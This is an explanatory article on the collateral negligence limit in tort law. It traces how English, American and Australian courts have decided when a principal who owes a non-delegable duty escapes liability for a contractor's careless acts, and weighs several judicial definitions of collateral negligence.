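# The collateral negligence limit on non-delegable duties

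## What is the collateral negligence limit?

The collateral negligence limit is a rule of tort law, the law under which injured people can claim compensation from whoever wronged them. In certain situations, a person who hires a contractor must compensate anyone the contractor carelessly injures, even if the hirer was not careless. Under the limit, the hirer does not have to pay if the contractor's carelessness had nothing to do with the danger that is the reason for this liability. Lawyers call such carelessness "collateral" or "casual". Courts in England and the United States both apply the rule, though they have had trouble saying exactly which carelessness counts as collateral.

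Every case involves three parties, as Smith (1941) explained in *Collateral Negligence*, an early American study. The principal wants work done, such as building a bridge, laying a sewer or painting a house. The independent contractor agrees to produce that result by their own methods and answers to the principal only for the result. The third party is a stranger, such as a neighbour or passer-by, whom the contractor or one of the contractor's workers carelessly injures. Older judgments call the principal "the employer", which is confusing because the principal does not employ the contractor as a firm employs its staff, and much of the law depends on that difference.

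### A rule, an exception and a limit on the exception

The law has three layers, and the first is the general rule that a principal is not liable for a contractor's negligence. The American Law Institute states this rule in section 409 of its Restatement, a summary of case law that binds a court only if the court adopts it. The California Supreme Court's *Toland v. Sunland Housing Group, Inc.* (1998) starts from section 409. The rule protects principals only from liability for the contractor's negligence, so a principal who carelessly hires an incompetent contractor is still liable for that choice under ordinary negligence rules.

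The rule has many exceptions. In the California Supreme Court's *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), Justice Kennard repeated an old judicial remark that the rule now matters mainly "as a preamble to the catalog of its exceptions". The important exception here is the non-delegable duty, which is a duty to see that whoever does the work takes care. The principal still owes this duty after handing the work to someone else, so if the contractor is careless, the principal has broken the principal's own duty. Despite the name, the principal is free to delegate the work and usually does. CLIC's *Employers' liability for injury caused by a third party*, a guide to Hong Kong law, explains that an employer may pass workplace safety tasks to a contractor but keeps the legal responsibility for them.

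Under the collateral negligence limit, a principal who owes a non-delegable duty is not liable for every careless act of a contractor. Halsbury's Laws of England covers the limit in its own paragraph, *Employer not liable for 'collateral negligence' of independent contractor* (2021). The California Court of Appeal explained the reasoning most clearly in *Smith v. Lucky Stores*, where a contractor was lowering a letter from a shopfront across a sidewalk. The court said that the reason for the principal's liability no longer applies when the harm comes from a risk other than the one that made the principal liable. The risk behind the duty is the original danger that led the law to make the duty non-delegable.

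A court that has found the contractor careless may therefore have to ask two separate questions. In an appeal involving the Washington Suburban Sanitary Commission, the Maryland Courts listed both: whether a jury could find that the Commission owed a non-delegable duty, and whether the acts that injured the plaintiff were collateral negligence.

Suppose a shopkeeper hires a roofing firm to mend the gutter on a low shed behind the shop, and a roofer carelessly puts his ladder through the neighbour's window. This job placed no special duty on the shopkeeper, so the general rule applies and the neighbour can claim only against the roofer and his firm. Next, the roofer strips old slates from the front of the building, above a busy pavement. Falling slates are an obvious danger of this work and call for a barrier or netting. A court could well hold that the shopkeeper owes the people below a non-delegable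 duty, in which case the shopkeeper is also liable if the roofer puts up no barrier and a slate hits a pedestrian. At the end of the day, the roofer reverses his van without looking and knocks down a cyclist. He is leaving the same job, but the shopkeeper's duty arose from the danger of falling slates. Bad driving is a different danger, so the roofer's negligence is collateral and the shopkeeper is not liable for it.

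Real cases are usually harder to classify. If the roofer had left a hammer on the parapet and the wind had blown it onto someone's head, lawyers could argue either side. In *Padbury v Holliday and Greenwood Ltd* (1912), a tool blew off a window sill in a similar way, and the English court found the negligence collateral. The California Supreme Court conceded in *Privette* that the line is "shadowy".

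### Being careful, and seeing that others are careful

The leading modern account of non-delegable duties in England comes from the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson at a pool in Basildon and suffered a serious brain injury. A contractor, Beryl Stopford, who traded as Direct Swimming Services, had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, neither of whom worked for the education authority.

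Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, saw two possible duties. The authority might have owed only a duty to take reasonable care in what it did itself, through its own employees. It could then defend the claim by showing that it had chosen a suitable contractor and had not otherwise been careless. Or it might have owed a duty to procure reasonable care from whomever it got to run the lesson, so that carelessness by the teacher or the lifeguard would put the authority in breach. The court held that, on the facts the girl's lawyers had pleaded, the authority owed the wider duty. The court did not decide whether anyone at the pool had been careless. A lower court had struck out this part of the claim before trial, and the Supreme Court's decision let it go forward.

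The wider duty still concerns care and does not guarantee safety. Lord Blackburn drew this line in *Hughes v Percival* (1883), where a builder had cut into the wall between two houses and part of both collapsed. He thought the owner who had ordered the work had to see that those doing it used reasonable skill and care, but did not have to ensure absolutely that the neighbour's wall would come to no harm. Likewise, if a slate hits a pedestrian although the roofer took every reasonable precaution, the shopkeeper has broken no duty of this kind.

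Vicarious liability, by contrast, is liability for another person's wrong because of the relationship with that person, typically an employer's liability for an employee. The employer need not have broken any duty, or even have owed the victim one. The test is whether the employee acted within the scope of employment, meaning the range of acts for which the employer is liable. In Smith's example, a filling station owner is liable if an attendant changes a customer's oil and puts the plug back so badly that it falls out on the road, because mistakes like this are part of running the business. The owner is normally not liable if the attendant loses his temper and throws eggs at the customer.

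According to Lord Sumption, vicarious liability has stretched to some relationships that closely resemble employment, but it has never covered truly independent contractors. Lady Hale, who agreed with him in the UK Supreme Court, showed what follows with three imaginary schoolgirls, each hurt by carelessness in a swimming lesson:

- Amelia's parents pay for an independent school, so she can rely on a contractual promise to secure care for her safety.
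- Belinda's local authority employs its own swimming teachers and is vicariously liable for them.
- Clara's state-funded school buys its lessons from an outside provider, so she has neither protection and can succeed only if the school owes her a non-delegable duty.

Lady Hale thought that an ordinary person would be perplexed to hear that Clara alone could not sue her school.

Because of the collateral negligence limit, a non-delegable duty does not put Clara in quite the same position as Belinda. Lord Denning explained this in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951), a hospital case. He said that where a hospital owes a patient a duty to treat with care, it makes no difference whether the careless doctor is on the staff or an outside contractor. But for collateral or casual negligence, the hospital can escape liability if the careless person was a contractor. Similarly, the shopkeeper would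 have had to pay the cyclist if he had employed the roofer and sent him out in the van on shop business.

Judges use these labels differently. For Lord Sumption, liability under a non-delegable duty is personal and has nothing to do with vicarious liability. In *Privette*, the California Supreme Court called the American version, as it applies to dangerous work, "in effect a form of vicarious liability". The disagreement probably matters less than it seems. Smith thought the choice of label made no difference to whether negligence is collateral, although it could affect punitive damages, for which a court has to consider the principal's own state of mind.

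### Two families of non-delegable duty

In Lord Sumption's view, English law has no single theory of when a duty is non-delegable, but the cases fall into two broad groups. In one, a principal hires a contractor to do work that is dangerous in itself or liable to become so as it goes on. Most of the early English cases are about hazards in public places, often on or beside a highway. American courts met the same problem at about the same time. In *Chicago v. Robbins* (1862), the United States Supreme Court held a landowner liable when a passer-by fell into a hole that the landowner's contractor had dug in the adjoining sidewalk and left uncovered.

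American judges now speak of work that carries a "peculiar risk", a special danger that calls for special precautions. The word "peculiar" is misleading. The risk has only to be a recognisable danger that arises out of the work itself and, as the California Supreme Court pointed out in *Privette*, it need not be unusual for that type of work or unusually great. The shopkeeper's falling slates could therefore qualify even though roofers deal with them every day.

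Lord Sumption called this group "large, varied and anomalous" and suggested that many of its distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary hazards were arbitrary and might be ripe for re-examination. He did not re-examine them himself, because a swimming lesson is plainly not extra-hazardous. The hazard cases are therefore still law in England, though open to some doubt.

The other family rests on a protective relationship, such as that between a school and its pupils or a hospital and its patients. Prisons and care homes are other likely examples. The UK Supreme Court said these duties have three characteristics. They arise from a relationship that existed before the careless act. They require the defendant to protect a particular class of people against a particular class of risks, which is more than the usual duty not to injure others by one's own conduct. And because of the relationship,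 they are personal to the defendant, whoever does the work. The court's test for these duties also includes the collateral negligence limit, so the defendant is liable only if the contractor was negligent in the very function that the defendant handed over and "not in some collateral respect".

Protective duties have recently grown in Australia. *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church for the Diocese* (2026), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a priest's sexual abuse of a 13-year-old boy in 1969. Mondaq's *High Court Appeal (Judgment)* reports that the majority held the diocese liable for breaching a duty to ensure that reasonable care was taken to prevent foreseeable injury to the child while he was under a priest's care, supervision or control. The boy could not rely on vicarious liability because the priest was not an employee, and Australian courts confine vicarious liability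 to employment, as Siavelis (2026) noted in *High Court widens exposure for organisations working with vulnerable people*.

The judges had to overrule *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003) to reach this result. Under *Lepore*, a non-delegable duty could not extend to protection from intentional crime. Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) describes the change as an expansion of strict liability for churches and other bodies that look after children. If a serious crime can fall inside the duty, a wrong cannot count as collateral merely because it was deliberate, at least in Australia.

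### What turns on the answer

When negligence is found to be collateral, the careless worker is still liable to the victim, and so is the contractor who employs that worker, provided the worker was acting within the scope of employment. Smith stressed that by this stage nobody disputes that someone has committed a tort. The limit decides only whether the principal must pay as well.

When the contractor can pay, it may not matter much whether the principal is also liable, because a principal who has compensated the victim can usually recover the loss from the contractor. In California the principal has a right to "equitable indemnity" from the contractor at fault, and Lord Blackburn observed in 1881 that an English principal could bargain for an indemnity in the contract. The principal's liability gives the victim the convenience of another party to sue, and perhaps a quicker settlement.

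If the contractor is insolvent or uninsured, however, the victim bears the loss when the negligence is collateral. When the negligence falls within the non-delegable duty, the principal pays and is left with an indemnity claim against a contractor who has no money. According to the California Supreme Court in *Toland*, courts created the American exception for dangerous work in the late nineteenth century so that an injured person would still have a source of recovery if the contractor could not pay.

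How often contractors are unable to pay damages is open to argument. Glanville Williams, a legal scholar who disliked non-delegable duties, wrote in 1956 that contractors are often far wealthier than the people who hire them, and he doubted that the occasional insolvent contractor justified such complicated rules. Lady Hale replied in the UK Supreme Court that this hardly fits a world in which large organisations may outsource their responsibilities to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance. She gave no figures, but her description fits the case before her, in which an education authority had bought swimming lessons from a sole trader.

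The principal is not always the wealthier party, however. Franklin Privette, the defendant in the California case, was a schoolteacher who owned a few rental properties. He hired a roofing firm to work on one of them after checking its references, licence and workers' compensation insurance. He was not there when one of the roofers fell from a ladder while carrying buckets of hot tar and was burned. The California Supreme Court rejected the roofer's claim under the peculiar risk doctrine because workers' compensation already covered the contractor's own employees. It would not have covered a passer-by with the same burns. If the roofing firm had also been insolvent, Privette's liability to the passer-by could have depended on whether a court called the foreman's decision to send hot tar up a ladder collateral.

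## Where did the rule come from, and what did Padbury decide?

English judges developed the general rule before the limit, in cases about hired coachmen. In *Laugher v Pointer* (1826), four judges split evenly over whether a man was liable for the negligent driving of a coachman supplied by a stable keeper. Chief Justice Abbott and one colleague thought he was not liable, because he had not chosen the driver, could not dismiss him and did not pay his wages. Their view prevailed in *Quarman v Burnett* (1840), on almost identical facts. Two elderly ladies had hired a coachman from a woman who let out horses and drivers. The court held that he was not their servant and that they were not liable for his driving.

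In *Ellis v Sheffield Gas Consumers' Company* (1853), the court held that a principal who orders illegal work cannot escape liability by hiring a contractor to do it. Smith considered this the first major exception to the rule. In 1861, the owner of a delayed vessel asked for another exception, and the judges who granted it introduced the word "collateral".

### The bridge that would not open

A railway company hired an independent contractor to build a bridge across a navigable river. The Act of Parliament that authorised the bridge allowed the company to hold up a vessel only for as long as it took to clear the bridge of traffic and raise it. The contractor built the bridge so badly that it would not open, and the plaintiff's vessel waited more than three days. The company relied on the general rule, arguing that the contractor alone should pay because it was independent and had been negligent.

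In *Hole v Sittingbourne Railway* (1861), the Court of Exchequer rejected this defence. Parliament had required the company to provide a bridge that opened. The company had not provided one, and it made no difference whose bad workmanship was the cause.

Chief Baron Pollock, who presided over the court, rested his decision on a distinction between "mischief which is collateral" and mischief that results directly from the act which the contractor agreed and was authorised to do. Baron Wilde also stressed this distinction. A bridge that stays shut is mischief of the direct kind. If one of the builders had dropped a hammer onto the deck of a passing barge, Pollock would presumably have called that mischief collateral, because dropping the hammer was not part of the work the company had hired the contractor to do, and the company's duty to provide an opening bridge did not concern falling tools.

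The UK Supreme Court said in *Woodland* that *Pickard v Smith*, also decided in 1861, appears to be the first reported case of a non-delegable duty. The word and the kind of duty it now limits therefore became prominent in English law at about the same time.

### Lord Blackburn's passage in Dalton v Angus

The most influential statement of the law came twenty years later, in a dispute about a coach factory. According to Casemine's *Dalton v. Henry Angus & Co*, the building had been a house until 1849, and its conversion added a heavy brick pier that pressed on the soil at the edge of the plot. In about 1876, the public commissioners who controlled the land next door hired a contractor to dig there and, according to LawTeacher's *Dalton v Angus & Co* (2019), to pull down the house on the site. The digging removed the soil that supported the factory, and part of the building collapsed.

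Most of the argument in the House of Lords was about property law, particularly whether a building that had stood for more than twenty years had gained a right to support from the neighbour's soil. The House held that it had. It also rejected the commissioners' argument that the damage was their contractor's doing and not theirs, and held both the commissioners and the contractor liable.

Lord Blackburn gave the main speech on this second point in *Dalton v Henry Angus and Co* (1881). He said the general rule since *Quarman* had been that a person who employs another is "not liable for his collateral negligence" unless the two are master and servant. From this he concluded that someone who employs a contractor is "not liable for the negligence of that contractor or his servants".

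Lord Blackburn then stated an exception: if having something done places a duty on the person who orders it, that person cannot escape the duty by delegating it to a contractor, and remains liable to "those injured by the failure to perform it". He cited *Hole*, *Pickard v Smith* and *Tarry v Ashton* (1876), where a badly secured fixture above a highway fell on a passer-by.

Two years later, in *Hughes v Percival*, the case about the wall between two houses, he pointed out that in every case on the subject the law had imposed a duty on the party held liable. A contractor's carelessness did not by itself make the principal liable.

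### A gas main, a heap of soil and an exploding lamp

Between 1896 and 1899 the Court of Appeal decided three cases about accidents in or beside streets. In each case the judges had to distinguish negligence for which the principal was liable from collateral negligence.

The first was *Hardaker v Idle District Council* (1896). A district council hired a contractor to lay a sewer under a street. While digging, the contractor negligently broke a gas main, and the escaping gas exploded in a house. Keeping a right to direct or supervise a contractor's work does not make the contractor an employee, so the plaintiffs could not rely on vicarious liability. They had to show that the council had failed in a duty of its own.

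Lord Justice Lindley held the council liable, although it could say that it had hired the contractor to build a sewer and that nothing was wrong with the sewer. He thought the council's duty was wider than that. A council that digs up a street must see that the digging does not damage the gas pipes, as well as end up with a proper sewer. But he also limited this liability. If a contractor performs the council's duty, the council performs it through him and is "not responsible for anything more". It is not responsible for his negligence in other respects, as it would be if he were its servant. Lindley said that such negligence was sometimes called casual or collateral.

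Lindley took the principle from Lord Blackburn's speech in *Dalton*. He warned that it was "not always easy to avoid mistakes" in applying this principle or any other, and said he could not reconcile an earlier decision, *Butler v Hunter*, with the other cases. Lord Justice Rigby reached the same result with a definition based on the contractor's work instead of the council's duty.

In *Penny v Wimbledon Urban District Council*, the council had hired a contractor to make up a road that the public already used. He left a heap of soil in the road without a light or a barrier, and the plaintiff fell over it in the dark. The council lost in 1898 and again in the Court of Appeal in 1899. Digging up a road in use will create hazards for the people using it, and the council had to make sure that somebody dealt with them. Lord Justice Romer added that accidents from casual or collateral negligence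 cannot be guarded against beforehand and "do not come within this rule".

The judges disagreed openly only in the third case. The National Telephone Company had hired a contractor to solder joints for its wiring. His workman heated a blowlamp by dipping it into a pot of molten solder, a common method that the court considered proper. But the lamp had a defective safety valve, and it exploded and injured a passer-by.

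The company's lawyers accepted that someone had to heat the lamp, but argued that the company had not hired the contractor to heat it in molten metal, and certainly not when the safety valve was out of order. Justices Wills and Lawrance heard the case in the Divisional Court in November 1898, and ICLR's *Holliday v. National Telephone Company* lists "Collateral Negligence" among its subject headings. Wills agreed with the company. He thought the accident was "about as typical an instance of negligence merely casual, collateral, or incidental" as anyone could conceive.

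The Court of Appeal reversed him in *Holliday v National Telephone Company* (1899). Lord Justice A. L. Smith said that a person who carries out dangerous work near a highway has a duty to see that it does no damage to passers-by, and will find it very difficult to avoid liability by blaming a contractor. He relied on *Hughes v Percival* and on *Black v Christchurch Finance Company* (1894), a Privy Council decision.

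Wills was probably looking at the last few seconds before the accident, when a workman put a faulty lamp into a pot, and the Court of Appeal at the whole operation of using molten metal on a public highway, which it found dangerous in itself. The Court of Appeal said that the negligence was not collateral but, as Smith complained, did not define the term. A trial judge who read both judgments in 1900 would have known that using a faulty blowlamp was not collateral negligence, but would have had little guidance on what kinds of negligence were collateral.

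### Did "collateral" always limit the exceptions?

Romer and Lindley used the word to limit a principal's liability under a non-delegable duty. Smith argued that the judges in *Hole* and Lord Blackburn in *Dalton* had earlier used "collateral negligence" merely to restate the general rule. On his account, the phrase became a limit on the exceptions only later, when there were many more of them and principals badly needed a limit.

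Smith's argument starts from the judges' position in 1861, when the general rule was well established, *Ellis* had made one exception to it, and the plaintiff in *Hole* wanted another. He thought it natural for the judges to reassure people that they were not abandoning the rule altogether. By speaking of collateral mischief, they could say that principals were still not liable for how a contractor carried out the work, even if they were liable when the finished result fell short of what a statute required. Smith compared the finished result to a loaf on the pantry shelf, and the contractor's work to the kneading of the dough.

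The exceptions then multiplied. The most important came from *Bower v Peate* (1876), which held principals liable for ordering work that will naturally cause injury unless someone takes steps to prevent it. This could apply to many building jobs, and no statute set out what the principal had to achieve. Smith said that defendants looked for protection and relied on the judges' literal words in *Hole*. By the time of *Holliday*, lawyers were applying a phrase to an ordinary workman's accident that judges had first used about a statutory duty to provide a working bridge.

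Lord Blackburn's passage gives this theory a good deal of support. Smith pointed out that the first sentence would still state the general rule correctly without the word "collateral", and that the term "collateral negligence" does not appear in *Quarman*, the case Lord Blackburn gave as its source. The next sentence of the passage begins "So that" and repeats the rule for contractors without the word, which suggests that Lord Blackburn did not think "collateral" narrowed the rule. He also did not add an exception for collateral negligence when he came to the principal's own duties.

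In 2007, the High Court of Australia quoted a modern statement of the law that puts the word "collateral" after the exception, whereas Lord Blackburn's passage puts it before the exception, as part of the general rule. Under the modern statement, a road authority must ensure that a contractor takes reasonable care when work on a public road puts people at risk, but the authority will not be liable for "casual or collateral acts of negligence by the contractor". The word plainly limits the exception there.

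But the end of the passage fits Smith's theory less well. Lord Blackburn made the principal liable to people injured by a failure to perform the duty, not for everything the contractor might do while the duty lasted. If a contractor's negligence is not a failure to perform the duty, the exception does not apply and the general rule does. That is the modern limit, though Lord Blackburn did not set it out as a separate rule.

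He also contrasted contractors with servants, and this gives "collateral" a distinct meaning. A master's vicarious liability does not depend on any duty of the master's own. On this reading, collateral negligence is negligence that falls outside the principal's own duty, and a master is liable for a servant's collateral negligence while a principal is not liable for a contractor's. Lindley read the passage this way in *Hardaker* and gave no sign of thinking that he was adding to it.

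*Hole* raises a similar difficulty. Smith accepted that after *Hole* the railway company kept its usual protection from claims about negligence during construction. The company would therefore not be liable for its contractor's negligence on the project, even though it owed a non-delegable duty. Smith was right that the judges were defending the general rule, but they could hardly defend it in that case without also limiting the new exception.

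The dates also fit his argument poorly. The dispute over the hole in the Chicago sidewalk returned to the United States Supreme Court in *Robbins v Chicago* (1866), and Smith quoted the court in a footnote. The court said that a principal is liable if an obstruction in the street results directly from the acts that the contractor agreed and was authorised to do. The principal is not liable if the obstruction is "purely collateral to the work to be done" and entirely the contractor's wrongful act. The court cited *Hole*. So five years after *Hole*, and ten years before *Bower v Peate*, judges were already using "collateral" to decide which street accidents a principal had to pay for.

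Smith's history therefore seems right about emphasis and timing in England, but overstated in what it claims about meaning. His account of why Pollock chose the word is an inference from the state of the law in 1861, as Smith acknowledged by wording it cautiously. English lawyers had more reason to argue about collateral negligence after 1876, and they did so in the cases of the 1890s. But the limit was probably already present in 1861, in the idea that a principal answers for a failure in one particular duty. It was easy to overlook when Parliament had written the duty down, and harder to overlook once judges had to work out the limits of common-law duties.

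### The pickaxe that nobody left in the road

Writers and judges have cited *Penny* for one of the best-known examples of collateral negligence, a workman who leaves a pickaxe in the road. Smith traced the example to page 76 of the law report and found that it was only a hypothetical that one of the lawyers raised in argument. The accident in *Penny* did not involve a pickaxe, and the Court of Appeal did not have to decide the hypothetical.

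The mistake seems to have grown by repetition. In *Hyman v Barrett* (1918), New York's highest court cited the example in a case about a board that a workman had knocked from a window sill into a courtyard. In *Boylhart v Di Marco and Reimann* (1936), the same court put the pickaxe first in a list of things for which a principal is not liable, followed by a stone dropped from a bridge, a negligent blast and a dislodged board. The stone came from a real accident, in *Reedie v London and North Western Railway* (1849), and a reader who saw the two together would naturally have taken the pickaxe for a real accident too. In Smith's view, an argument had by then acquired the status of a decision.

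The pickaxe example is less obvious than its fame suggests. The plaintiff in *Penny* fell over a heap of soil on a dark road, and a person who tripped over a pickaxe there would be hurt in much the same way, so the difference has to lie in how the obstacle got there. Making up a road always produces heaps of soil, so a council that orders the work can expect them and arrange for lights, whereas a pickaxe lies in the road overnight because somebody forgot it. That may be a sensible place to draw the line. But people who dig up roads use pickaxes every day and sometimes forget them, and the Court of Appeal never had to answer a plaintiff who made that argument.

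### The tool on the window sill

The principals lost in *Hardaker*, *Penny* and *Holliday*, but the principal won in *Padbury* (1912), where a tool had actually been left in the wrong place.

The defendants in *Padbury v Holliday and Greenwood Ltd* were the main contractors on a building job. (Holliday here is part of the defendants' name, not the passer-by injured in the telephone case.) They had hired a sub-contractor to install some windows, so under the rule they were the principal and the sub-contractor was the independent contractor. One of the sub-contractor's workmen left a tool on a window sill, and it blew off and hit the plaintiff, who sued the main contractors. The court held that the workman's act was collateral negligence and that the main contractors were not responsible for it.

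Lawyers remember the case mainly for a sentence they attribute to Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton. He is supposed to have said, in substance, that a principal is liable for the negligence of a sub-contractor's workman only if the nature of the work, and not merely its performance, placed a duty on the principal to take precautions. The case was reported in the *Times Law Reports*, which often condensed judgments into reported speech, so the wording of the contrast between "nature" and "performance" may be partly the reporter's.

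A careless person can make almost any job dangerous. If that were enough to create a duty, principals would owe one for almost every job, and little would remain of the general rule from *Quarman*. The plaintiff therefore has to show that the job is dangerous even when no one is careless. The telephone company's contractor was using molten metal on a public highway, which was dangerous however skilled the workman was. Fitting a window frame is not dangerous in the same way, and the tool on the sill became a danger only because of where the workman put it and how the wind blew.

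This explains the result, but leaves it unclear whether the main contractors owed a non-delegable duty at all. On one view they owed none, because installing windows did not by its nature call for special precautions. The general rule would then decide the case, and "collateral" would mean no more than Smith thought it meant in *Dalton*. On another view they did owe a duty to people below, perhaps to see that a window frame did not fall on them, but that duty did not cover a loose tool. Only on this second view is *Padbury* an example of a limit on a non-delegable duty. The finding that the negligence was collateral fits either view, but the wording attributed to Fletcher Moulton fits the first better, because it concerns whether the work placed any duty on the principal.

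Smith did not mention *Padbury* in his article, although the case offers some evidence that judges were still using the word in its older sense in 1912.

The plaintiff could also reasonably argue that a falling tool was an ordinary danger of fitting windows above a place where people walk. Workmen need tools for the job, and the sill is the nearest flat surface to put them on. A main contractor could guard against the danger with a board or a net. The Court of Appeal had taken this broader view in *Holliday*, where it considered the whole operation in the street and not just the workman's last mistake. In *Padbury* the court focused on the tool and the man who left it there, much as Wills had focused on the lamp. The two decisions are consistent only if fitting windows above passers-by is a different kind of work from soldering beside them, and not just less alarming.

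## How have judges tried to define collateral negligence?

By 1912 lawyers had plenty of examples of collateral negligence but no agreed definition. Smith thought that courts relied on the examples too heavily. A list of negligent acts that included driving a car and crossing a street would not help anyone decide whether a driver was negligent, because people do both carefully every day. A list of collateral acts is no more useful. Smith also compared asking whether an act is collateral to asking how high is "up", because he thought the question had no answer until someone said what the act was collateral to.

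Judges had proposed at least five definitions of collateral negligence by the end of 1899. *Holliday v National Telephone Company* is a good case for testing them because two courts disagreed about it. A lamp with a faulty safety valve exploded when it was dipped into molten solder. Justice Wills thought dipping the lamp was collateral negligence, but the Court of Appeal did not.

### Negligence outside the principal's duty

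In *Hardaker v Idle District Council*, Lord Justice Lindley defined a contractor's negligence as collateral unless it is a failure to perform the principal's duty. He added that the principal is liable for a failure of duty "whether the failure is attributable to negligence or not". His test was therefore whether the contractor had left the principal's duty unperformed, and the kind of mistake mattered only as far as it affected that question.

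Lindley's definition works well when a statute spells out the duty, such as a railway company's duty to provide an opening bridge or to fence its line. But judges have to work out common-law duties for themselves, and Smith pointed out that the definition then risks becoming circular. If a council asks why it is not liable for a particular careless act, the court replies that the act was collateral. If the council then asks why the act was collateral, the court can only say that the council owed no duty in respect of it, which repeats the first answer in different words.

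Whether the exploding lamp was collateral negligence under Lindley's definition depends on how broadly the company's duty is stated. Lord Justice A. L. Smith held that the company had to see that the work did no damage to passers-by. On that view, the explosion was plainly a failure to perform the duty, but so was any other carelessness on the job that hurt a passer-by, such as a workman leaving his lunch bag where someone would trip over it. The company would have preferred a narrower duty, perhaps one to keep people away from the pot of solder, which might not have covered a faulty valve. Lindley's definition is consistent with either duty and gives no reason to choose between them.

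The best reply to Smith is that a court can avoid the circularity by deciding what the duty covers before it looks at the accident. A judge deciding whether there was a "breach of contract" must also first ask what the parties promised, and nobody finds that circular, because the judge can read the contract. Lindley more or less followed this method in *Hardaker*. Anyone who opens up a street has to dig among gas pipes, so the council's duty had to cover the pipes whatever this contractor went on to do. Smith's objection is therefore right about Lindley's sentence taken alone, because the sentence doesn't explain how to determine the duty, but it is weaker against Lindley's reasoning in the case.

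A defendant can argue for a narrow reading of even a written duty. Smith cited a 1915 Texas case about a railway that had to fill or plank over all the spaces between its tracks. A defendant can read "all spaces" to mean only those the work itself opened, not those the contractor opened through carelessness. Smith conceded that this reading "requires considerable strength".

### Negligence outside the contracted work

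In *Hardaker*, as Smith quoted him, Lord Justice Rigby defined collateral negligence as any negligence other than "imperfect or improper performance of the work" the contractor was hired to do.

Under Rigby's definition, the words "imperfect or improper" make the principal liable for the contracted work even when the contractor does it badly. A cruder test appears in *Lawrence v Shipman*, a nineteenth-century Connecticut arbitration. The arbitrator said that a principal is liable for harm that results when the contractor faithfully performs the contract, but generally not for negligence "not done under the contract but in violation of it". Most contracts presumably call for reasonable care, so this test would excuse the principal almost every time a contractor was careless.

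But a court still has to decide what "the work" was. To hold the council liable, Rigby had to treat laying a sewer as including the digging, and proper digging as including care for the gas main. Smith thought this brought back the problem with Lindley's definition, because the work becomes "laying a sewer without doing X", where X is whatever the contractor did wrong.

Smith added that this wording makes it easier for defendants to escape liability, because they can point out that the contract does not mention the dangerous object. In *Ewing v Litzmann* (1916), a fence that the builders had put up fell on the plaintiff. The Texas court accepted that the fence was an incident of constructing the building, but stressed that the owner's contract had not required a fence.

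The telephone company's lawyers made the same kind of argument about the lamp. Heating it was a separate, preliminary step if the work was joining wires, but if the work was soldering in the street, the workman was already doing it when the lamp exploded.

A court can answer this argument by looking at how people in the trade normally do the job. The Arkansas Supreme Court did this in *Pine Bluff Natural Gas Company v. Senyard* (1913). A gas company had hired a contractor to relay street paving, and he piled materials in the road. A woman drove her buggy into a heap of gravel at night and was thrown out. According to Smith, whose account instead describes a ditch and a car, the court asked whether the danger came from doing the work "in the usual and only practical way".

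Under the usual-methods test, dipping the lamp was part of the work because it was common practice. The test does not cover the broken valve, because no trade usually works with one. Rigby could answer that using a bad tool for a normal step is what "improper performance" means. That seems the most natural reading of his words, and it would make the company liable, but only if a court first accepts the wider description of the work.

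### Accidents that nobody could guard against

Other judges asked what the principal could have expected. The idea goes back to a dispute about two adjoining houses, recounted in isurv's *Bower v Peate*. The defendant hired a builder to pull down and rebuild his house. The work involved removing soil that supported the plaintiff's house, so the builder also had to underpin that house. He did the underpinning badly, and the plaintiff's house was damaged. The court held the defendant liable for not making sure that the necessary precautions were taken.

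The defendant in that case knew, or should have known, that the digging would take away the neighbour's support, and the underpinning was the precaution against this. But Chief Justice Cockburn, in words that Smith quoted, was willing to excuse a principal for injury from "negligence which he had no reason to anticipate". Lord Justice Romer put the idea more strongly on the appeal from the Queen's Bench Division's decision in *Penny v Wimbledon Urban District Council*, where he referred to accidents that "cannot be guarded against beforehand".

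Taken literally, Romer's words would make hardly any accidents collateral. The lamp or barrier that would have saved the plaintiff in *Penny* from the heap of soil would also have saved them from a pickaxe lying beside it. Similarly, the telephone company could have had a barrier put round the soldering to keep the passer-by out of reach of the blast, so the exploding lamp was not collateral on this reading either.

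Cockburn's version is more promising because it concerns what the principal had reason to expect, but Smith found a difficulty in that too. A worker is negligent only if a reasonable person in the worker's position could have foreseen harm, so a court that asks whether negligence was collateral has already found the harm foreseeable. If the same foresight made the principal liable, the principal would be liable for every negligent act and no negligence would be collateral. If the test requires some other kind of foresight, a lawyer has to be able to tell a client which acts the client is supposed to foresee.

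Smith answered that the two questions differ in scope. A worker has to foresee the consequences of a particular act, such as reversing a van without looking, while a principal has to foresee the dangers of an operation, and can do so when ordering it. Suppose a shopkeeper's roofer knocks down a cyclist while driving away from the job. The roofer could have seen the danger by looking in his mirror, but the shopkeeper had no more reason to expect bad driving when he ordered a new roof than when he ordered a delivery of bread.

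This is a good reply, but it requires more than foresight. Shopkeepers know that tradesmen drive vans and that some drive badly. The shopkeeper is not liable because bad driving is not a danger that roofing adds to the ordinary dangers of life. Neither Cockburn's phrase nor Romer's contains that qualification.

The lamp raises the same difficulty, because Cockburn's wording leaves unclear whether the telephone company had to anticipate the fault itself or only the general kind of accident. The company had no particular reason to suspect the lamp's valve, but it had good reason to expect that someone might get hurt if a workman used molten metal and a hot lamp beside a pavement. Later English judges have not treated Romer's remarks as a complete guide either. In *Salsbury v Woodland* (1969), a Court of Appeal judge thought that a trial judge who had drawn support from them had applied a "far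 too stringent" test.

### Incidents that leave no trace

Justice Wills defined collateral negligence more concretely, as a mere incident in the course of the work, "leaving no trace upon the completed work". Smith called this a doctrine of disappearance.

It fits the bridge that would not open in *Hole* and the badly secured fixture in *Tarry v Ashton*, because in each case the finished structure still had the fault when it caused the harm. It also makes the negligence with the lamp collateral, as Wills said, because the explosion did not affect the finished joints.

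Principals are often liable for dangers that disappear, which counts against Wills's definition. Courts have held them liable when a contractor dug a trench beside a road and left it unfenced, and someone fell in, even though the contractor would fill in the trench when the work was done. In *Pine Bluff Natural Gas Company v. Senyard*, the gas company had to pay even though the gravel was there only until the contractor used it for the paving.

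Wills did not need to wait for an American case, because the Court of Appeal had decided *Hardaker* two years before he gave judgment. In *Hardaker*, a gas main was broken during the building of a sewer, and such a break does not make the sewer itself defective.

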